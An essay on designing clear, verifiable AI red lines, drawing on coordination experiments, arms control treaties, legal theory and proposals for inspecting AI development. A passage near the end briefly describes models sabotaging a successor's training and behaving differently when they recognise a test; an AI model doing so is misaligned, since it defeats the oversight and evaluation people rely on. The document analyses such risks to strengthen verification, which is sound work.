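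The survey is evidence against the view that ordinary people find nuclear use unthinkable, though answering a survey is very different from ordering a nuclear strike. Paul's explanation fits well with Schelling's. A government worries about setting a precedent only if others will treat its first use as a break with the past, and they will because "none" is so different from "some". A drafter doesn't have to settle whether revulsion or self-interest keeps the line in place, because both support the same line.

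Zero is also the only amount that nobody has to justify choosing over a nearby number. An army that fires 101 gas shells under a limit of 100 can claim that it has hardly broken the rule, but an army that fires one under a rule of "no gas" cannot. A complete ban on a kind of thing is therefore usually easier to agree on than a limit that allows a certain amount of it. A compute threshold such as 10^26 operations is an amount, so something else has to make it stand out.

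A total ban is easy to accept only while nobody depends on what it forbids. States could leave their nuclear weapons unused after 1945 without giving up a regular practice. AI developers already use AI throughout their research, so "no AI in AI research" would stand out very well but would require them to give up a great deal. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons requires giving up much less, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. Some total bans will become harder to accept with every year that the drafters wait.

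### Can negotiators create a line?

In September 2025, more than 200 people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to reach an international agreement with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, on what AI must never do or be used for. The French Center for AI Safety organised the Call with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The organisers did not endorse any particular line and left the definitions to later talks, but they gave examples, including bans on AI control of nuclear launches, on AI systems that pass themselves off as human, and on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation.

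One critic objected in an online discussion that almost none of these examples had a clear threshold. Models keep getting better at tests of self-replication, and no score stands out from the one just below it. The critic invented some rules in the same style, such as a ban on AI that threatens the jobs of any substantial fraction of the population, and argued that nothing in the Call distinguished its own examples from the invented ones.

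The objection holds for self-replication, which comes in degrees. It is less convincing for nuclear launches, where the line is "none" and the two presidents had already named it.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety, accepted that lines on AI behaviour have a grey zone, but said that if no threshold stands out, people should agree on one. AI might improve so gradually that nobody notices the point of no return, and he argued that an arbitrary line would then be much better than none. He pointed to aviation and nuclear power, where regulators set a maximum probability of catastrophe. He thought nobody would have minded much if they had set it ten times higher or lower.

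Aviation supports only part of this. Its safety standards allow a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems about once in a billion flight hours, and that number is arbitrary. But it works whether or not rival aircraft makers would have converged on it, because each maker needs the regulator's certificate before it can sell a plane. An authority can therefore impose an arbitrary line, but American and Chinese AI developers have no common authority.

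Better evidence comes from games in which nobody can enforce anything. In an experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, summarised by Isoni and colleagues, two players had to match on one of two outcomes. One outcome paid player A 600 points and player B 200, and the other did the reverse. The pair reached A's preferred outcome in 19 percent of cases. When A could first send B a non-binding message, they reached it in 96 percent. When A instead moved first, without B being told what A had chosen, they reached it in 62 percent. So a non-binding announcement can make an option focal between people who want different things, and it favours whoever makes it.

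*Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* summarises earlier experiments in which messages from one side worked better when players had to choose between outcomes that favoured different people, and messages from both sides worked better when players needed reassurance, as in a stag hunt. Parties bargaining over where to put a line should therefore unite around one proposal from one source. Once they agree on the line, each should publicly commit to keeping it.

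In real negotiations, each side can respond to the other's proposals. When Isoni and colleagues gave players 90 seconds to exchange offers over the discs, the players first made sure they claimed all the available money, then made the shares as equal as they could. They used nearness only to settle who got the larger share when some inequality was unavoidable. Negotiators would probably treat an invented number the same way, so it has to look fair before its prominence can help.

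People also don't always agree on what is fair. In an earlier experiment by Mehta and colleagues, two players could pool four aces worth £10 and had to divide the money without conferring. If one had contributed three aces, an equal split would give each player £5, while a split by contribution would give them £7.50 and £2.50. About half the players with three aces asked for £5, and another 24 percent asked for £6, a compromise that failed whenever the partner asked for £5. Countries with many chips and countries with few could easily deadlock in the same way over a limit on computing power.

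Negotiators can therefore make a line stand out, but they have to agree on a single line, not just on the need for a threshold, and it has to burden the parties evenly enough that none wants to reopen the question. Segerie also suggested leaving the precise definitions to a technical body that would update them as the science advances. Each update would give an unhappy party a chance to ask for a different number. This could still work if the parties agreed in advance to accept whatever the body announced, but their focal point would then be the body rather than the number.

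By early December 2026, governments had not reached the kind of agreement the Call asked for. Its organisers had presented the Call to the UN Security Council, and more than 300 prominent people had signed it. The organisers had also begun looking for a minimum line that every large developer already accepted, starting with AI that automates AI research. Even on this, the companies' 2025 policies set different thresholds. OpenAI's included AI that produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. Anthropic's was AI that made two years of average progress in one year.

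Segerie had earlier defended the Call by pointing to about 300 media reports that Nobel laureates wanted global regulation of AI. He thought this coverage was a good result even if no policy followed, but two governments that read all of it would still have had no reason to draw the same line.

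## Word the line so that every case falls on one side

After the parties pick a line, they still have to agree on which cases fall on each side, and they can fail at this even if everyone is sincere. Suppose two developers have promised to pause when an AI system becomes "dangerously capable". One may pause while the other carries on, each thinking it has kept the promise. The one that paused will then suspect the other of cheating.

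### Two honest observers

Suppose two observers each measure a quantity that is subject to a limit. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with the same typical size, called the standard error. If the true value is exactly at the limit, each observer is equally likely to read it as over or under, so they disagree 50 percent of the time. If it is one standard error from the limit, each observer puts it on the correct side 84 percent of the time, so one is right and the other wrong 27 percent of the time (2 × 0.84 × 0.16). At two standard errors, they disagree only 4 percent of the time.

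If a case lies one standard error from the line, halving the error puts it two standard errors away and cuts disagreement between observers from 27 percent to 4 percent. For a case exactly on the line, halving the error doesn't help, and observers still disagree half the time. If they have opposite stakes in the result and each leans by one standard error towards the reading it prefers, they disagree about that case 73 percent of the time. American and Soviet officials had this sort of trouble with a 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests.

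A drafter can avoid much of this by choosing a line with few cases near it, such as "no gas". The drafter can also specify in advance what happens when readings differ. If the commitment counts the line as crossed whenever either observer reads the value as over, both will reach the same verdict once they have exchanged readings. However, this rule causes false alarms. A system one standard error below the line would trigger the response 29 percent of the time, while a system one standard error above it would fail to trigger it less than 3 percent of the time.

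Vague words have much the same effect as measurement error, but better instruments don't reduce that effect. Two people can look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model gives "significant" help to an attacker, because each has their own idea of how much is significant and neither knows how far apart those ideas are.

### How a small doubt spreads

The generals who could not be sure their messengers had got through were in an extreme version of this position. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein turned their puzzle into a game played by email. In a version for two developers, A and B, only A can discover whether there is a danger, and a danger is less likely than not. If there is one, each developer gains 1 when both pause and loses 2 when it pauses alone. A developer that carries on gets 0, and one that pauses when there is no danger always loses something. If A discovers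 a danger, its computer emails B's, which replies automatically, and the computers keep confirming each other's messages until one gets lost. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost.

1. If A finds no danger, it carries on and its computer sends nothing.
2. If B receives nothing, either there is no danger or the warning got lost. The first is far more likely, so B carries on.
3. Suppose A's computer has sent a warning and received no reply. Either the warning got lost or the reply did. The warning is slightly more likely to be the one that got lost, because B's computer could only have replied if the warning had arrived. In that case B is carrying on. A therefore has a less than even chance of company if it pauses, and pausing alone costs twice what a joint pause gains. A carries on.
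4. Suppose B's computer has replied and heard nothing more. Its reply is slightly more likely to have got lost than A's next message, and if it did, A is carrying on for the reason in step 3. So B carries on too.

The same reasoning applies after the fifth message and the fiftieth, so neither developer pauses, even though both know about the danger and want to pause together.

Rubinstein found this paradoxical, since common sense suggests that people would act after a dozen confirmations. The experiments on level-k thinking found that most people stop reasoning after a few steps, and companies probably do too. The game is therefore better evidence of which doubts hinder coordination than of how much they hinder it. Unclear wording can create the same doubt even when every email arrives, because A can't be sure that B read the warning as a warning.

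The theory of global games, introduced by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme in 1993, deals with uncertainty about a quantity. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to pause, and the danger from a new system is x, between 0 and 1. A developer gets x if both pause, x − 1 if it pauses alone, and 0 if it carries on. They agree to pause whenever x is above 0.2. If both see the same published figure for x, the agreement can hold, because each gains by pausing when the other does.

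Now suppose each developer measures x privately, with a standard error of 0.01, and has no other information about it. A's reading is exactly 0.2. B's reading is as likely to be below 0.2 as above it, so pausing is worth 0.2 − 0.5, or −0.3, to A. A would rather wait for a reading of about 0.21. B reasons the same way, and once A expects B to wait for 0.21, A waits for about 0.22. The threshold keeps rising until it reaches 0.5, where pausing is worth zero to a developer that thinks the other has an even chance of pausing. The developers have more than doubled their limit, although neither broke its word and their measurements were very good.

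The stag hunt has the same weakness. Each party has to be two-thirds sure that the other will cooperate, but a party whose reading is right at the line can be only half sure. Laboratory tests suggest that the effect is real but weaker than the theory predicts. Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels (2004) found that players used cut-offs and acted together more readily when everyone saw the same number, though the difference was modest. For a drafter, giving the parties a shared reading can matter more than giving each an accurate one.

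### When nobody knows where the danger begins

AI developers can't say at what point a system would escape their control. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how groups behave when they know a danger exists but not where it begins. They put students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could add to a common pot by buying up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid each member €0.05, but if the pot fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, knowing that neither was binding.

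Ten groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, and eight of them reached it. More than half of the students bought exactly 15 chips, an equal share, which the paper calls "the obvious focal point". For ten other groups, the threshold could be any number from 100 to 200, and a spinning wheel determined it after they had bought their chips. All ten fell short, averaging 77 chips. These groups had proposed higher targets than the others, 166 chips on average compared with 152, and their members had pledged slightly more. But 82 percent of those members gave less than they had pledged, compared with 2 percent of those who knew the threshold.

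Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect. When groups knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten reached the threshold. Parties may therefore be able to keep to a line while unsure how bad a disaster would be, provided they all know where the line is.

The difference comes from how much one extra chip lowers the chance of disaster. An expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.05, a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of 100 chips, an extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. In a range of R chips, it is worth €15/R. That covers the €0.95 only if R is below about 15.8, so the students face a coordination game when the range is narrower than this and a prisoner's dilemma when it is wider.

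Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction by comparing ranges of different widths in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*.

| Where the threshold could lie | Groups sure to avoid the loss, out of 10 | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
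| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 treatment each had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. Widening the range by five chips on either side ended cooperation on the full target.

Clearing up the doubt later is less effective. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six played a ten-round game, and some began with a threshold that could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, the experimenters unexpectedly told some groups that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower range improved cooperation, and not reliably. Parties that sign a vague commitment and promise to define its terms later may find, as these groups did, that habits have already set in.

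The players were students with equal stakes, playing for small sums. The games also differ from a safety commitment in that missing the threshold brought the loss automatically. A drafter who can't locate the real danger can still put a line in a known place, but the parties then have to penalize crossing it themselves.

### Ban a kind or cap an amount

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. To keep the five countries from building battleships under another name, the negotiators had to define what counted as one. Limits on a kind of thing often rest on numerical thresholds, and the negotiators used two. They defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than 8 inches. They also specified that tonnage be measured with the ship fully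 crewed, armed and supplied, but without fuel or reserve boiler water.

The definition left little doubt about which ships were battleships. But the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers below 10,000 tons, and the navies soon began building cruisers close to that size with 8-inch guns. Britain's wartime C-class cruisers had displaced only about 4,000 tons. The negotiators had chosen 10,000 tons partly to accommodate Britain's newer Hawkins class, which displaced slightly less, and this maximum became the standard size. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan had to meet again in London to limit their total cruiser tonnage.

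A cap on an amount pushes cases close to the limit, where two honest observers are most likely to disagree and small violations are hardest to detect. Italy's Zara-class cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton treaty limit by well over 1,000 tons. A drafter who has to use a cap should specify the method of measurement in the text and consider whether it would still be dangerous for every party to stay just below the cap. If so, the cap is too high or the parties also need a limit on the total.

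A ban on a kind of activity leaves no margin to fill, but parties can still cross it gradually if its terms are loose. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling described how a child gets around an order to stay out of the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Then he wades about, a little deeper each time, until his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. No single step was worth a quarrel. A developer that has promised to keep humans in charge of its research could likewise let AI write the code, then suggest the experiments, then choose among them.

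Some people think vagueness can help here, because a party that doesn't know exactly where the response begins will stay well back. The poker chip arithmetic suggests when this works. Suppose a response would cost a developer 15 and is equally likely to begin at any of R steps. Each step adds 15/R to the expected cost. A developer that gains 0.95 per step stops at the near edge of this doubtful zone when R is 15, but crosses the whole zone when R is 16. Vagueness deters only when the response costs the developer more than it would gain by crossing the whole zone, and a vaguer line makes the zone wider.

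A better defence is to forbid the first step as well, if it differs in kind from what came before. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a closed meeting in London in December 2025, where 76 experts discussed AI red lines. One proposal was that AI could recommend actions in running critical infrastructure but could never execute them without human intervention. Whether this line is discrete depends on what counts as intervention. When discussing military AI, participants warned that a person might simply approve whatever the system proposed, and that outsiders would struggle to tell this from real control.

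Another proposal at the meeting was to ban systems that update their own weights, the numbers set during training, while in use. A system either does this or it doesn't. But the ban would not cover the use of AI to help train the next model, which participants said had already begun. Like the critic of the Global Call, they thought any limit on such a continuous process would look arbitrary. A drafter who wants a ban to cover the whole danger may have to make it less crisp.

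### Rule or standard

Lawyers call a line such as "do not drive above 55 miles an hour" a rule, and one such as "do not drive at an excessive speed" a standard. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished them by whether lawmakers decide the law's content before people act or leave a court to decide it afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to study the question in advance, but less to follow and apply, because drivers and courts don't each have to work out what speed is excessive. Kaplow therefore favoured rules for conduct that is common and similar from case to case, and standards for conduct that is rare and varied.

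Rivals without a common court have more reason than Kaplow's drivers to do the work of writing a rule. Kaplow's comparison assumes that a court will eventually say what a standard means, but American and Chinese AI developers share no court. If they agree not to train "excessively dangerous" systems, each will have to interpret the phrase and guess how the other interprets it. Even if they shared a court, its first ruling might come after the harm. Kaplow's reasoning would otherwise seem to favor standards for frontier AI, because only a few developers train the most capable models and each new model differs from the last.

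Kaplow also pointed out that a rule can be complex. Lawmakers can write different speed limits for different vehicles, roads and weather. But in a focal point, every extra condition gives the parties more to remember and more to disagree about.

The British government recommends that developers define risk thresholds through "specific, testable observations", so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met one (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*). This is a good test of a commitment's wording, and a drafter can apply it before anyone signs. She could write up twenty imaginary cases, most of them close to the line, and give the same file to readers from each party who may not confer. If twenty readers split 18 to 2 on a case, two of them picked at random would disagree about 19 percent of the time. The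 cases that divide readers show which words need more work. The test doesn't help when the parties have different information, as rivals usually do.

Experts seem to want lines that pass this test, but they don't seem especially keen on numerical ones. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that outside parties should be able to verify a threshold scored highest, at 1.56. Enforceability scored 1.46 and international harmonisation 1.14. The statement that thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges scored only 0.62, and about a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with it.

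These answers are consistent, because "no gas" contains no number and outsiders can check it, while a stated probability of catastrophe is a number that nobody can check. The respondents also worried that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it (1.20), as happened with cruiser tonnage. They wanted thresholds to be future-proof (1.47), by which the researchers meant frequently updated. That is harder to reconcile with a focal point, because parties can converge on a changing line only if they all know when it changes and to what. The researchers drew respondents mainly from an expert network of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and did not ask them whether thresholds were a good idea.

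### "Precursors" in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The ban is outright, but its definition of superintelligence doesn't draw the clear line that a focal point needs. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of the bill, defines superintelligence partly as a system with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A system also counts if somebody could easily modify it to reach that level. Readers have to decide which humans to compare it with, how many tasks make a broad range and how much modification still counts as easy. Two people who had tested the same model in late 2026 could sincerely disagree about whether it already met the definition.

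The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six it lists is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, points out that the sponsors' own press release said existing models can already automate research to build smarter AI. If so, the ban covers systems that the leading developers use every day. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" is open to argument, but Reason notes that the bill does not apply that qualifier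 to "automate".

If the bill covers every frontier model, its line is as clear in practice as "Shut it all down", because all of them are on the forbidden side. But one legislator could vote for it because they want to shut down current systems, while another votes for it because they want to prevent something that doesn't yet exist. Both votes would count toward passing the bill even though the two legislators hadn't agreed on a line.

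A national law can work despite some vague wording. The bill would create a federal agency to write detailed rules, and American courts could settle what "greatly" means or refuse to enforce a criminal law too vague for people to follow. That matters when the maximum sentence is 20 years. An agreement between Washington and Beijing that used the same words would have no such agency or court to clarify them. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. It would need to define that term, because the September bill mentions it once without defining it.

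Pistillo uses a similar word in a stricter sense. His *precursory capabilities* are skills a model must have to do a particular dangerous thing. He suggests that standards bodies list them for each danger, so that every developer watches for the same ones. "Could not happen without" is a narrower test than "could lead to", which covers almost anything, including a faster chip. Testers can also check for each skill separately. Such a line would still trigger early, since harmless models may have many of the same skills, so it is better used to require closer scrutiny than to impose a ban.

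### The case for judgement

Many people who work on AI safety would rather judge each system on its merits, usually through a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and other dangerous industries already rely on such arguments. A fixed rule forbids some harmless systems and permits some dangerous ones, and these errors become more common as the technology moves away from what the rule's writers had in mind. Developers can also design around a rule more easily than around a reviewer who may ask any question and expects them to prove their case. Schuett and colleagues found moderate support for requiring a safety case once a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.97).

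A safety case is probably a better way to find out whether a system is safe than any line a drafter could write in advance, but on its own it is a poor way for rivals to coordinate. A long technical argument may persuade one careful reader but not another. If each developer approves its own safety cases, the others see only that it has decided to go ahead, which it might have done anyway. The survey respondents nearly all agreed that conflicts of interest can affect how people set thresholds (1.54), and the same conflicts would affect how a developer judges its own safety cases.

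A drafter can combine judgement with a clear line by making the commitment depend on a yes-or-no question about whether the judgement has been made. The commitment might read, "We will not begin a training run above this size until the named panel has published its approval." The panel can weigh evidence as flexibly as it likes, because the other parties don't need to agree with its reasoning, only to know whether it published an approval before the run began. The size that triggers the review can be somewhat arbitrary and fairly low, since a run caught by mistake is reviewed rather than banned.

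If each country appoints its own review panel, a rival may suspect that the other's panel approves everything, and the argument over what "dangerous" means becomes an argument over what counts as a real review. A joint panel avoids this problem, but the parties have to agree on its members and on what happens when they are evenly divided. The text should settle in advance how to handle a tie, most simply by treating it as a refusal.

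## Make crossing the line visible to others

Anyone can see whether a review panel has published its approval, but rivals also need to know that nobody has secretly started the training run without it. A party will keep its word if it expects to lose more from getting caught than it gains by cheating, so rivals don't have to catch every breach. A drafter can estimate how likely and how quick detection has to be.

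### How much detection is enough

Suppose two developers play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a developer gets R if both hold back, P if both race, and T if it cheats while the other holds back. It values next round's payoffs at d times this round's, where d is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If one developer cheats, the other notices before the next round with probability q. Both then race in every later round if the other notices; otherwise, the other keeps holding back.

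Cheating once gains T − R straight away. Getting caught costs R − P in every later round, and those losses together are worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today. Restraint therefore holds if

T − R ≤ q · d · (R − P)/(1 − d)

If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.8, a developer gains 2 by cheating and loses 0.8 × 2/0.2 = 8 if caught. To deter cheating, the chance of detection, q, must therefore be at least 2/8 = 0.25, so an inspector who catches one breach in four is just good enough. The threshold is the same for a developer that plans to cheat in every round until somebody notices.

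If the other side always discovers cheating, but only after k rounds, the cheat collects 5 a round for k rounds and 1 a round after that, instead of 3 throughout. Restraint holds if d^k is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which here is 0.5. Since 0.8³ is 0.512 and 0.8⁴ is 0.41, k can be at most 3. A fixed delay of four rounds therefore fails to deter cheating. An inspector with a 25 percent chance per round of catching a persistent cheat also takes four rounds on average, but she does deter cheating because she might catch it in the first round.

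These results assume that payoffs stay the same from round to round, that nobody knows which round will be the last, and that the threat to race forever is believable. The first assumption is the least likely to hold for AI. If one round of cheating were worth more than 11, because it gave a lead that nobody could close, even certain detection would not deter it. Patience matters nearly as much. With d at 0.9, q need only be 0.11, but with d at 0.5 it must be 1. A company that thinks the race has an even chance of ending within the next round should use a d no higher than 0.5, however patient it is otherwise.

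False alarms make everything harder. Let f be the chance in any round that an alarm goes off although nobody has cheated, and suppose that the parties can't tell a false alarm from a true one. The condition becomes

T − R ≤ (q − f) · d · (R − P)/(1 − d(1 − f))

With the same numbers, the probability of detecting a violation, q, must be at least 0.25 + 2f, where f is the false alarm rate. A false alarm rate of 5 percent raises the required q from 25 percent to 35 percent, and if the rate is above 37.5 percent, even certain detection is not enough. False alarms raise the requirement because a party has less reason to comply if the alarm may go off anyway, and less to gain from preserving an agreement that is likely to collapse by mistake. Even at a 5 percent rate, two honest parties have only a 60 percent chance of getting through ten rounds without a false alarm.

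### Three nuclear test bans

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1958. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris, which aircraft can collect far outside the testing country's borders. A small underground explosion looked much like an earthquake on the seismographs of the time, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963 it had reduced its demand to seven inspections a year. The Soviet Union, which suspected that the inspectors would be spies, offered two or three.

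The 1963 test ban treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect a breach without anyone's permission. Negotiators gave up on banning underground tests. The treaty largely ended the fallout from the signatories' own tests, but the arms race continued through underground testing.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each side had to measure the other's explosions from a great distance, so seismologists estimated yield from the magnitude of the shock, which rises by roughly 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield. If a magnitude reading is too high by 0.3, the yield estimate is too high by a factor of about 2.5, and a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like one of nearly 380.

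The early American estimates had a built-in error of about that size. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada, where the Americans had calibrated their formula. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the tests were within the limit. The two governments had agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations. That allowance reduces false alarms from small errors, but it can't correct a formula that consistently overestimates yields. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, and two years later they brought the treaty into force with on-site measurement of the larger tests.

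The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion, so any confirmed explosion is a breach, whatever its yield. The treaty's monitoring network was still unfinished in 2006 when it detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. But the network could miss a test with the force of a few kilograms of explosive, and in 2019 American intelligence officials said Russia had probably carried out tests that broke the ban. The treaty provides for on-site inspections once it is in force, which would require ratification by several more states, including the United States and China.

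So "zero" removed the argument over measurement, though others may still miss very small tests. That is better than the 150-kiloton limit if such tests have little military use, because a party then gains little from cheating undetected. A drafter should compare what a party could gain from breaches too small to detect with what it would lose if caught in a larger one.

### Promises without inspectors

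On the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union made the same promise in 1982, and Russia dropped it in 1993. Everyone would know at once if a state broke such a pledge, but by then a nuclear war would have begun, and the threat of renewed competition would mean little.

Rivals want to know beforehand whether a state is ready to break its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, but its war plans are secret, so they can only look for indirect signs. For decades China appeared to store most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which made a surprise attack harder and the pledge easier to believe. A promise not to release an AI model that could help design a pathogen has the same weakness. Release is public, but the developer may already have built the model and be using it internally. To make the promise credible,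 the developer would have to add some visible restraint on what it does before release.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and outside experts disagreed for years about whether to believe them.

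The first senior scientist to defect arrived in Britain in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect, and Russia's president admitted the programme in 1992. If a round lasts a year, that delay is far longer than the three rounds in the example above. It also suggests that a drafter shouldn't rely on leaks alone, even when thousands of people know part of the secret. However, an employee of an American AI company risks much less by talking than a Soviet scientist did.

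States later spent years negotiating an inspection system for the convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of American biodefence laboratories and drug companies.

### Why parties refuse to open the door

Coe and Vaynman (2019) show in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* how those two complaints can both be true, though they sound contradictory. A state can prove that it isn't arming by letting others look, so fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why rivals so seldom agree to limit their weapons. They argue that such agreements are rare because inspectors see too much. For example, someone who checks a military base for forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base.

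In their model, state B may secretly arm, and state A may watch it. A deal without inspectors holds only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right side is what B stands to gain by cheating. λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, W is what B could then expect from a conflict, V is what B gets if the deal collapses, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ is the discount factor. The left side is what B stands to lose. S is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and τ is the chance that A notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. A successful attempt becomes visible anyway, so B loses the surplus whether the attempt succeeds or A catches it first. If secret arming rarely succeeds in any one round, A can manage with fairly poor intelligence.

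If A's intelligence isn't good enough, B can admit inspectors, which raises τ. But the inspectors' knowledge would also help A in a war or an arms race. The deal must reveal enough to deter B from cheating, but not so much that A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several arms races. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would expose its military weaknesses, and France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The limits on battleships succeeded because spies could count battleships without anyone's cooperation. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons each side could monitor for itself, as the 1963 test ban did.

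In the model, monitoring never gives a false alarm, but one of the paper's own cases involved one. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it had nothing to hide by then but thought the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 war. If a company refuses access, its rivals may likewise be unable to tell whether it is hiding a breach or a trade secret.

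### What outsiders can see of AI development

Chips and data centres are the easiest things to see, so a limit on how much computing power a party owns is much easier to check from outside than a limit on its use. A few manufacturers make nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and their sales records show roughly how many each buyer has. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph their construction and cooling equipment. None of this reveals what the chips are doing, because the same data centre can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run experiments. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general difficulty, which is that states may want to curb a military competition without giving up the civilian uses of the same technology.

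An inspector can learn more about use from training records. During a run, a developer can save copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and settings for each stretch in between. The inspector can then rerun a random sample of stretches and check whether the results match the saved copies. If the developer has falsified a share s of the stretches, n checks will catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. If a tenth are false, three checks give a 27 percent chance, just above the 25 percent that the earlier example required. If one in a hundred is false, she needs 29 checks to reach 25 percent.

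An honest rerun may not match exactly because of small numerical differences between machines, so the inspector has to allow some tolerance or raise false alarms. She can also check only the runs that the developer has declared. To find undeclared runs, she needs a list of all the developer's chips and some account of how it used them over time. Counting the operations in a run raises separate difficulties, which belong in a discussion of compute thresholds.

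Outsiders can also test models. Anyone can do so after release, and companies often give selected testers access shortly before. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even testing shortly before release is too late, because a model may do its worst damage inside the company months earlier, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on company procedures that testing the finished model can't reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

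Recursive self-improvement would happen in internal research, which is the hardest thing to observe. Research can speed up without a new building, and the results may not lead to a release for months. At present, the best way to observe it is to send people inside the company.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit, estimated in November how fast Anthropic's models were improving. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working on the estimate. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free in the analysis.

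Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), but could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and capabilities. Inspectors would have to audit that split under any cap on research compute.

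The doubling was METR's best guess, compared with March 2024 to October 2025, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The main evidence was a composite of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated the speed-up in their own work at about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

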